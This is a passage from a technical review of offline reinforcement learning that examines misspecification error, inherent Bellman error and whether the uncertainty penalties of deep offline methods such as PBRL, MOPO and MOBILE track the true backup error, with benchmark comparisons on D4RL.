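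*A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments where an action succeeds with probability 0.95 in the target environment and 0.75, 0.45 or 0.25 in the source environment. When the gap between these probabilities is large, an algorithm that relies only on the source-based estimate can do worse than one that ignores the source data. An algorithm that compares the source-based and target-based estimates had lower regret than the purely online baseline at every gap tested.

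These methods still need to be given a limit on the bias. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) lets the limit vary by direction, which helps if the two environments are known to differ in only a few respects. The learner widens its offline confidence ellipsoid by ρ‖x‖_{M_bias⁻¹}, where the matrix M_bias and the number ρ describe how large the bias can be in each direction. The paper notes that bandit feedback does not determine M_bias and ρ without additional structure. An offline learner is in a worse position because it cannot test the model at state-action pairs missing from the real data.

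Another option is to give the doubtful transitions less weight. At e₂ in the worked example, the root-mean-square error is 0.35 with no generated transitions and 0.29 with eight at full weight. Giving each of the eight a weight of 0.2 reduces it to 0.15. But much of this gain occurs only because the model's upward bias happens to offset the downward bias from the ridge penalty. If P̃(g|e₂) were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the best weight would reduce the error only from 0.35 to 0.34.

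The right weight therefore depends on the unknown bias, and fixed rules are unreliable. *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples* (2024) tested seven weightings on five video games from the Procgen collection, with 40,000 samples from one set of levels and 1,000 from the levels of interest. Neither dataset worked consistently alone, nor did weighting the two equally. In the game Miner, using only the large dataset gave extremely poor results.

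### Features that are only approximately linear

The linear assumption fails when no coefficient vector reproduces the backup exactly. Let D(s,a) again be the part of the backup that a linear approximation φᵀw omits, and suppose |D(s,a)| is at most ε at every pair, where ε without a subscript is now a fixed error level, not noise. The biased-target bound covers the omissions at the sampled pairs, and the omission at the query adds at most ε more. Misspecification therefore adds an error of at most

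ε√K‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} + ε.

If the rewards and the transition probabilities are each within ε₀ of linear, with the transition error measured by the sum of absolute differences, then ε is at most Hε₀.

In their work on randomised value iteration, Zanette and colleagues obtained a bound with √(dK) instead of √K because they bounded the length of the vector Σ_τ φ^τD(s^τ,a^τ) by the sum of its terms' lengths. Treating the biases as one vector, as in the general bound above, gives the smaller √K.

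The factor √K‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} measures how far the regression has to extrapolate. In the earlier mixture example with negative weights, suppose the true backup lies ε below its linear approximation at the pairs that follow the first law and ε above it at the mixed pairs. The fit at a pair that follows only the second law is then off by 2.85ε, close to the bound of 3.08ε. Tabular regression never amplifies the bias this way.

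More data does not remove this error. When the data cover the optimal policy well, the elliptical norms along its path are about √(d/K), so the bound becomes ε(√d + 1) for any K. PEVI can account for the error by adding ε√K‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} + ε to its penalty. The proof of its guarantee needs only a valid uncertainty quantifier, so it still holds, and the loss rises by at most 2Hε(√d + 1). With d = H = 10 and ε = 0.01, this increase is at most about 0.83, where no policy's return can exceed 10.

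To set this penalty, the learner must know ε or an upper bound on it. The learner can detect nonlinearity among the state-action pairs in the data, but cannot observe D(s,a) at a pair unlike any of them.

### Inherent Bellman error

Assuming nearly linear transition probabilities is demanding because the backup of every possible value function must then be nearly linear too. Value iteration needs this only for the functions it actually backs up, and the inherent Bellman error measures violations of this weaker condition. For any suitably bounded linear function φᵀθ at the next step, let V(s') be its maximum over actions. The inherent Bellman error is the largest error of the best linear approximation to the backup of V, over all θ, state-action pairs and steps.

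When the inherent Bellman error is zero, the problem satisfies the Bellman completeness condition introduced earlier. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues show that neither this condition nor the linearity of every policy's value function implies the other.

For a learner that gathers its own data, they prove that the loss per episode, averaged over K episodes, is of order

Hd/√K + H√d·I,

where I is the inherent Bellman error and values lie between −1 and 1. No algorithm can improve on this by more than constants and logarithms. Their algorithm, ELEANOR, widens the confidence radius by √K·I to allow for misspecification, just as the biased-target bound requires. The statistical cost of misspecification is thus proportional to I, but nobody knows an efficient way to run the algorithm, which has to optimise the coefficient vectors for all H steps jointly.

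This joint optimisation keeps every value function linear before the maximum over actions. PEVI's penalty and truncation break this linearity, and a low inherent Bellman error then doesn't limit how nonlinear the backups can be. The ε in the previous bound could therefore be large for PEVI even when I = 0.

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found an efficient offline algorithm that avoids this problem. Given n transitions, it returns a random policy whose expected loss relative to any comparison policy π is at most

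C_π × (a polynomial in d and H) × (√I + 1/√n).

The coverage factor C_π is √n times the sum over steps of ‖E_π[φ]‖_{Σ_h⁻¹}, where Σ_h is the feature covariance of the data at step h. C_π uses the norm of the average feature vector, which is never larger than the average norm in PEVI's guarantee. Even for I = 0, the guarantee using C_π was the first that required the data to cover only the comparison policy.

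The loss now depends on √I instead of I. If I is 0.01, √I is 0.1. Halving this part of the bound requires features with a quarter of the error. Golowich and Moitra prove that no offline algorithm can avoid the square root in general. They show that, even with only two features, two steps and four actions, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least a constant times √I + 1/√n for some MDP with inherent Bellman error at most I and some well-covered comparison policy.

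The square root arises because the algorithm must evaluate policies pessimistically. It alternates between improving a policy and finding the lowest value for that policy that is consistent with the data. Finding this value involves backing up linear functions under the current policy, but the inherent Bellman error I limits only the error of backups that take the maximum over actions. When I = 0, backups under any policy that picks the action with the largest φᵀθ are still exactly linear, but when I is small and positive, they may be far from linear.

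The remedy is to randomise the policy. At each state, a perturbed linear policy draws θ from a Gaussian distribution with mean v and covariance σ²I_d, where I_d is the identity matrix, and takes the action with the largest φᵀθ. Let f(θ) be the expected value of max_a φ(s',a)ᵀθ at the next state. The derivative of the maximum with respect to θ is the feature vector of the chosen action. The expected value of φᵀw under the perturbed policy is therefore the derivative, in direction w, of the Gaussian average of f around v. A standard formula for such derivatives gives

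E[ f(θ)(θ − v)ᵀw ]/σ².

An inherent Bellman error of I means that f(θ) is within I of a linear function of φ(s,a). Substituting that function for f changes the result by at most I × E|(θ − v)ᵀw|/σ², which is about 0.8‖w‖I/σ. The backup under the perturbed policy is therefore linear up to an error proportional to I/σ. The full result also has factors of d.

A larger σ makes the backup closer to linear, but it also makes the policy choose worse actions more often. If the resulting loss is proportional to σ, the sum I/σ + σ is smallest at σ = √I, where it equals 2√I. Golowich and Moitra choose σ of about √I.

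The comparison policy in the hard example is not optimal, so it remains open whether an offline learner can achieve a loss proportional to I when the data cover the optimal policy. The result is also consistent with the linear dependence on ε found for PEVI, because that calculation assumed that the backups of PEVI's own penalised value functions are within ε of linear. Nearly linear transition probabilities guarantee this, but a low inherent Bellman error does not.

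### Learned features

If the learner also fits the features to the data, ε depends on the fit. A learned feature map may assign the same vector to two state-action pairs with different transitions. If the dataset contains only one of them, the elliptical norm can be small at both even though D is large at the unseen one, and a low training error does not rule this out. To reduce such errors, *BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding et al., 2024) fits a bilinear transition model with learned features on both sides and a sparse core matrix, keeping only the dependences that conditional independence tests support. Its penalty replaces the elliptical norm with a separately trained score that is meant to be higher for transitions that are rare in the data. Its performance bound still depends on how many times each state-action pair on the optimal policy's path appears in the data, and becomes infinite if any of these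 pairs is missing.

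## Do the uncertainty penalties of deep offline methods measure this error?

PEVI can compute its penalty because the features are known and fixed. Deep offline methods use neural networks to estimate values, transitions or both, so they have no matrix Λ and need another measure of uncertainty. Most use either the disagreement among several networks or the randomness that a learned model predicts. Papers often justify these penalties by appeal to linear MDPs, but the practical algorithms do not meet the conditions this requires.

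### When the spread of an ensemble equals the elliptical norm

The usual argument extends the Bayesian interpretation of the elliptical norm to any λ. If the noise is standard Gaussian and w has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance I/λ, the log of the posterior density is, apart from a constant,

−½ Σ_τ (y^τ − φ^τᵀw)² − ½λ‖w‖² = −½(w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ) + constant.

The posterior therefore has mean ŵ and covariance Λ⁻¹, so the elliptical norm is again the posterior standard deviation of φᵀw.

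*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this result to justify a penalty that needs no matrix. Its algorithm, PBRL, trains ten networks to estimate action values and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of their outputs. The ten networks are meant to behave like ten draws from the posterior.

Linear models give such draws only with the right kind of randomness. For each member of the ensemble, one can add fresh standard Gaussian noise to every target and replace the ridge penalty by λ‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ is a draw from the prior. The solution is then ŵ plus a Gaussian vector with covariance

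Λ⁻¹(Σ_τ φ^τφ^τᵀ + λI)Λ⁻¹ = Λ⁻¹.

PBRL adds no noise to the targets, and its networks start from different random weights. In linear ridge regression the starting weights have no effect because the solution is unique. Ten linear models with the same targets would make identical predictions everywhere, even at pairs with no data. A variant, PBRL-Prior, adds a fixed random network to each member. Its closest linear counterpart keeps the random w₀ but omits the target noise, so the covariance is λΛ⁻². At a tabular pair with 99 visits and λ = 1, the spread is then 0.01, compared with an elliptical norm of 0.1. With N visits, the spread falls as 1/N, faster than the error, which falls as 1/√N.

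Neural networks trained from different starting weights learn different functions. Bai and colleagues fitted ten networks to 60 points in the plane and found that the spread of their predictions rose smoothly away from the data. In Walker2d, a simulated walking task, the spread was smallest for actions in the dataset, slightly larger after a small random perturbation, and large for random actions. These tests show that the spread grows with distance from the data, but they do not compare the spread with the error in the value estimate.

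The multiplier is also far from its theoretical value. For targets on recorded transitions, PBRL multiplies the spread by 0.01. Even if the spread were exactly the posterior standard deviation, a Gaussian error would lie within 0.01 standard deviations of zero only 0.8% of the time. PBRL uses a more pessimistic estimate when it improves the policy, because it maximises the lowest of the ten estimates. For Gaussian estimates, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, but this still does not give a bound that holds at every state-action pair at once.

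The spread also includes more than PEVI's Γ, which covers only the error of one backup. Each network's target uses that network's own estimate of the next step's value, so the spread at one step includes disagreement from all later steps. On a ten-step path with independent one-step errors of equal size, subtracting the accumulated spread at every step would remove about 22 one-step standard deviations in total, instead of 10. Giving all the networks the same target would avoid counting the same errors repeatedly, but *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum) identifies shared pessimistic targets as a critical flaw in many ensemble methods.

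### Artificial data in place of the ridge penalty

Penalising recorded transitions did not stop PBRL's networks from overestimating the values of out-of-distribution actions, those the dataset rarely or never contains in a given state. PBRL therefore adds artificial training points, using states from the dataset, actions drawn from the current policy, and targets it assigns itself.

Bai and colleagues analyse this step in a linear MDP. Let the artificial points have features φ_j and targets y_j, and drop the ridge penalty, so that the covariance is

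Λ̃ = Σ_τ φ^τφ^τᵀ + Σ_j φ_jφ_jᵀ.

By the biased-target identity, the one-step error is

φᵀŵ − (BV̂)(s,a) = φᵀΛ̃⁻¹ [ Σ_τ φ^τε_τ + Σ_j φ_jb_j ], where b_j = y_j − (BV̂)(s_j,a_j).

Ridge regression is the special case with d artificial points whose features are √λ times the unit vectors and whose targets are zero. (The paper prints λ instead of √λ, which would give a penalty of λ².) The second sum produces the regularisation term −λφᵀΛ̃⁻¹w, which is the bias from setting those targets to zero.

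The paper's theorem sets each y_j to the true backup (BV̂)(s_j,a_j), so every b_j is zero. If the covariance of the artificial points alone has all eigenvalues at least λ, only the noise term remains, and β‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} is a valid uncertainty quantifier by the self-normalised inequality.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that these targets are impossible to obtain in practice, because they require knowing the transitions at pairs outside the data. Having them would also make the dataset unnecessary. The eigenvalue condition means that the artificial features span all d dimensions, so a learner with exact backups at those pairs could find w by solving a linear system. The theorem also uses the √d·H multiplier, which applies to value functions fixed in advance, although PBRL reuses its data.

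The algorithm's actual target is the current estimate minus a multiple β_ood of the spread, truncated at zero. A tabular calculation shows what this does. Suppose a pair has N real observations with average target ȳ, M artificial points and spread U. If the learner refits repeatedly, holding the artificial targets fixed during each fit, the estimate Q settles where

N(Q − ȳ) + Mβ_oodU = 0, or Q = ȳ − (M/N)β_oodU.

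The effective penalty thus depends on both the spread and how often the algorithm samples the pair artificially. At a pair with no real data, every refit lowers the estimate by β_oodU until the spread disappears or the truncation takes effect. This is a reasonable way to suppress unsupported values, but the theorem does not cover it.

The experiments support some direct control of this kind. Performance was poor with no artificial points and improved with only two per state. An ordinary penalty on the size of the network weights, the nearest analogue of the ridge penalty, did not work at either strength tested. Setting the artificial targets to zero failed in the opposite way, because it also pushed the values of recorded actions towards zero. PBRL avoided this by starting β_ood at 5 and reducing it to 0.2 during training.

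### Penalising a learned transition model

Model-based methods put the penalty on the transitions instead. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state, generate short simulated trajectories from them, and subtract a penalty from each simulated reward. Let P̃ be the learned model, and let J(π) and J̃(π) be the expected discounted returns of a policy π in the true environment and in the model. If the rewards are known, then

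J̃(π) − J(π) = γ Σ_t γ^t E_{π,P̃}[ ((P̃ − P)V^π)(s_t,a_t) ],

where γ is the discount factor and the expectation follows π through the learned model. This is the earlier split that carries the next-step error through the learned model, applied at every step. Unlike P̂, a neural network that outputs a probability distribution has no negative weights, so the errors add up without being amplified.

Now suppose some function u and constant α satisfy γ|((P̃ − P)V^π)(s,a)| ≤ αu(s,a) for every policy and every pair. Subtracting αu from the reward then makes the return in the model a lower bound on the true return, and the policy π̂ that is best in the penalised model satisfies

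J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2α Σ_t γ^t E_{π,P̃}[u(s_t,a_t)]

for every comparison policy π. The factor of 2 arises as it does for PEVI. The difference is that MOPO's bound adds up the uncertainty along π's path in the learned model, while PEVI's uses the path in the true environment.

The guarantee depends on u, which Yu and colleagues assume is available. One valid choice is the total-variation distance between P̃ and P, with α equal to γ/(1−γ) times the largest one-step reward. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a distance of 0.01 would be 0.99 times that reward. Since P is unknown, the implementation replaces u with a heuristic. Each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a covariance for the next state, and the penalty is proportional to the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. Yu and colleagues say that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune α for each task.

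The predicted standard deviation is meant to capture the randomness of the next state, which more data cannot remove, whereas the error (P̃ − P)V^π comes from having too little data or a poor model. In a deterministic environment, a perfectly fitted network would predict a standard deviation of zero, so a positive value reflects poor fit. A positive value may still be a useful warning, but it is not guaranteed to be large wherever the model is wrong.

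### Does the penalised process remain linear?

In *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024) try to connect such penalties to the linear theory. Their method, ORPO, first trains a policy with the uncertainty added to the reward, so that the policy explores unfamiliar parts of the learned model. ORPO then relabels the simulated transitions with penalised rewards and uses them to train the final policy.

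The analysis treats the learned model as a linear MDP and fits it by ridge regression of the next-state vector s' on φ. With unit Gaussian noise, the posterior standard deviation of each coordinate of the predicted mean is again ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}. The calculation is correct, but it gives the uncertainty in the mean next state, not in the expected next-state value. The same norm appears because Λ depends only on the features, not on the regression target.

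Bounding a value error requires a further assumption. For example, suppose V changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the next state is its mean plus noise whose distribution is known and the same everywhere. The error in the expected value is then at most L times the error in the mean. The ORPO proof instead cites Jin, Yang and Wang's bound for value regression, which applies to P̂ but not to a model that places a Gaussian distribution around a predicted mean. The proof also lets the failure probability ξ approach 1, so the probability 1−ξ with which the bound is guaranteed to hold approaches 0.

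The claim that the penalised process is itself a linear MDP has a separate problem. The proof diagonalises Λ⁻¹ and concludes that (φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)^{1/2} is linear in φ, but diagonalising only rewrites this norm as the square root of a weighted sum of squares, which is not linear in general. For example, if Λ = 100I, the norm is 0.1 at (1,0) and at (0,1). A linear function with those values would equal 0.1 at (½,½), but the norm there is about 0.07. The claim does hold when the distinct feature vectors are linearly independent, as one-hot features are, because any function of φ is then linear on those vectors.

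Zhai and colleagues need linearity to apply the online regret bound of Jin and colleagues inside the penalised model. The error is easy to avoid if the model's transitions are linear, because the expected next-step value is then linear too. The learner knows the penalty, so it can regress only that value and subtract the penalty exactly. The experiments do not test the linear result, since they use neural ensembles with several heuristic penalties, including the largest predicted variance.

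### What each penalty measures

MOPO's penalty does not depend on whether an uncertain feature of the next state affects that state's value. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) address this in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MOBILE, computes a backup under each model in an ensemble and penalises the disagreement between the backups. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces MOMBO, which also penalises uncertainty in value. MOMBO passes the mean and variance of the next state through the value network by formula instead of drawing random samples.

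These quantities differ in a small example where a state-action pair leads to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability and the rewards are known. The table assumes accurate predicted variances, a negligible ridge penalty, and an ideal ensemble whose members vary as much as estimates from independent datasets would. It also assumes that MOMBO receives the full distribution of the next state.

| Visits and values of the two states | Typical one-step error | Elliptical norm | Next-state spread (MOPO) | Value spread (MOMBO) | Model disagreement (MOBILE) |
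|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 visits, values 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 visits, values 0 and 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 100 visits, equal values | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the disagreement between models follows the error in all three rows. The next-state and value spreads stay at 0.5 after 10,000 visits because they include transition noise, so penalizing them would make a learner avoid a gamble even when its odds are well estimated. The elliptical norm correctly shrinks with data but does not reflect that the two states have equal values.

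Disagreement between models can be zero even when their predictions are wrong. Suppose the next state has value 1 with probability 0.9 and value 0 otherwise. In about 35% of datasets with ten visits, all ten transitions reach the state with value 1. Tabular models fitted to resampled versions of such a dataset all predict 1, so they agree exactly, but the error is 0.1. The elliptical norm is 0.32 regardless of the outcomes.

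The MOMBO paper argues that random sampling, with feasible numbers of samples, gives poor estimates of the mean and variance of a backup. In the second row of the table, estimating each model's backup from ten sampled next states would create a disagreement of about 0.16 even between identical models, roughly 30 times the true error. Computing the moments by formula removes this sampling noise, but the penalty must still separate transition noise from uncertainty about the model.

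The most direct empirical test is to compare penalties with the actual error of the backup. Sun and colleagues did this and found MOBILE's penalty significantly closer to the true error than the other methods' penalties. They describe penalties on next-state prediction, such as MOPO's, as loose bounds. Their result favours MOBILE's penalty as an estimate of the one-step error, but PEVI's proof needs an upper bound at every state-action pair. A penalty slightly below the error at half the pairs could be closer on average than a valid bound and still permit overestimation.

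Sun and colleagues use "Bellman error" for the quantity they estimate, but the term usually means the difference between a value estimate and its own backup. The two are the same if the value network fits the estimated backup exactly. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) finds that this difference is a poor proxy for the accuracy of a value function. For example, if γ = 0.99 and an estimate is 5 too high at every state-action pair, its backup is 4.95 too high, so the Bellman error is only 0.05. PEVI's guarantee accounts for this by adding the one-step errors over the whole path.

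### What the benchmark scores isolate

Most of these methods have been tested on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets that includes the simulated running and walking tasks HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The results from 2020 to 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, and few isolate the effect of the penalty.

The closest comparison is between MOPO and MBPO, the earlier algorithm to which MOPO adds the penalty. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the average score over 12 D4RL datasets rose from 23.5 to 36.7, and MOPO did better on 11 of them. The exception was a Hopper dataset containing expert data, where the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7. The gain was much larger in a task that required a simulated four-legged robot to run at an angle not rewarded in the original data, where the average return was 2,531 with the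 penalty and 14 without it. Some of the D4RL results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 38 around MOPO's mean of 63.3 on one HalfCheetah dataset.

ORPO's improvement over MOPO provides little evidence about the penalty, because both methods use similar penalties and ORPO also changes how the policy explores the model and which algorithm trains the final policy. Zhai and colleagues report that the average score over 12 datasets rose from 50.8 to 67.5. Almost half of that gain came from one Hopper dataset, where the score rose from 21.1 to 111.0. The MOPO baseline in this comparison used newer datasets and different settings, and it scored 14 points more than in the original paper. That difference is about as large as the original gain from adding the penalty.

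Zhai and colleagues also tested a version of MOPO with the sign reversed, so that uncertainty increased the reward. It beat MOPO on some datasets. On a HalfCheetah dataset with expert data, its return in the learned model was higher than MOPO's, but its return dropped sharply in the real simulator, where the two methods performed comparably. Optimism therefore does not always hurt performance on the benchmark, although they found that removing the penalty from ORPO made it worse.

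PBRL averaged 74.4 over 15 datasets, and the best competing method that Bai and colleagues tested averaged 67.6. Again, the methods differ in many ways. The tests without artificial points are better evidence about PBRL's design, but they concern control of out-of-distribution values, not whether the ensemble spread measures error accurately.

The penalty interacts with other settings, which is part of the difficulty. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several heuristic penalties while varying the number of models and the length of simulated trajectories. Tuning these choices together gave much stronger performance, with settings very different from those then in use. According to Zhai and colleagues, no penalty in the comparison was best in every environment. Lu and colleagues describe the gap between the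 total-variation bound and the heuristics as a "breakdown between theory and practice".

### Using value inconsistency to train the model

Later work tries to improve the model rather than rely only on a better penalty. In *VIPO* (presented at ICML 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that heuristic uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. They add a term to the model's training loss that measures value inconsistency, the difference between values learned directly from the data and values computed through the model. This favors models that accurately predict the features of the next state that affect value.

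With ridge regression, value regression and planning with P̂ always agree, so their inconsistency is zero even when the noise and regularisation errors are large. With neural networks the two estimates can differ, and a disagreement means that at least one is wrong. They can still agree on the same error if both are learned from the same unrepresentative transitions. The method in *VIPO* can therefore correct a model that fits the data badly in ways that affect value, but agreement between the estimates does not provide the uncertainty quantifier that PEVI needs.

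### Learning without explicit conservatism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism* (2025) questions whether a penalty is necessary. Its Bayesian method, Neubay, trains a policy to perform well on average over the environments that are plausible given the data. The policy can use its observations during deployment to infer which environment it is in.

The paper illustrates the difference with a two-armed bandit in which the data cover one arm far better than the other. A learner with a large enough uncertainty penalty always chooses the well-covered arm, which can lower its total reward. Suppose the well-covered arm always gives a reward of 0.6 and the other gives a fixed reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The pessimistic learner collects 60 over 100 rounds. A learner that tries the other arm once and then keeps the better arm collects 67.8 on average,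 and still collects 59.4 if the other arm gives nothing.

Neubay also simulates much longer trajectories than most model-based methods, typically 64 to 512 steps. Versions with short trajectories failed because they severely overestimated values. Each simulated trajectory ends with an estimated value V̂, and any error in V̂ feeds back into training. With γ = 0.99, this estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Longer trajectories therefore reduce the influence of errors in V̂ but increase reliance on the model. Methods usually keep trajectories short because model errors accumulate, but longer ones can help if the model is accurate enough, even without a penalty on its uncertainty.

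A defender of pessimism could reply that PEVI's guarantee holds in every linear MDP, with high probability over the data, and requires no prior over environments. A Bayesian policy can do better on average but has no such protection if the prior is wrong. The bandit example also depends on being able to try the unknown arm with little loss and then switch. A doctor testing an unfamiliar treatment, or a robot attempting an unfamiliar movement, may not get another attempt.

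Recent evidence also supports uncertainty penalties. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses an ensemble to track uncertainty over long simulated trajectories and applies a MOPO-style penalty. Its policies, trained entirely on offline data, consistently outperformed model-based baselines that ignored uncertainty, in tests that included real four-legged and humanoid robots. Pessimism is therefore compatible with long trajectories. Neubay's results show that overestimation can be controlled without an explicit penalty, but the robot results show that even a heuristic penalty can still help when the learned model is imperfect.
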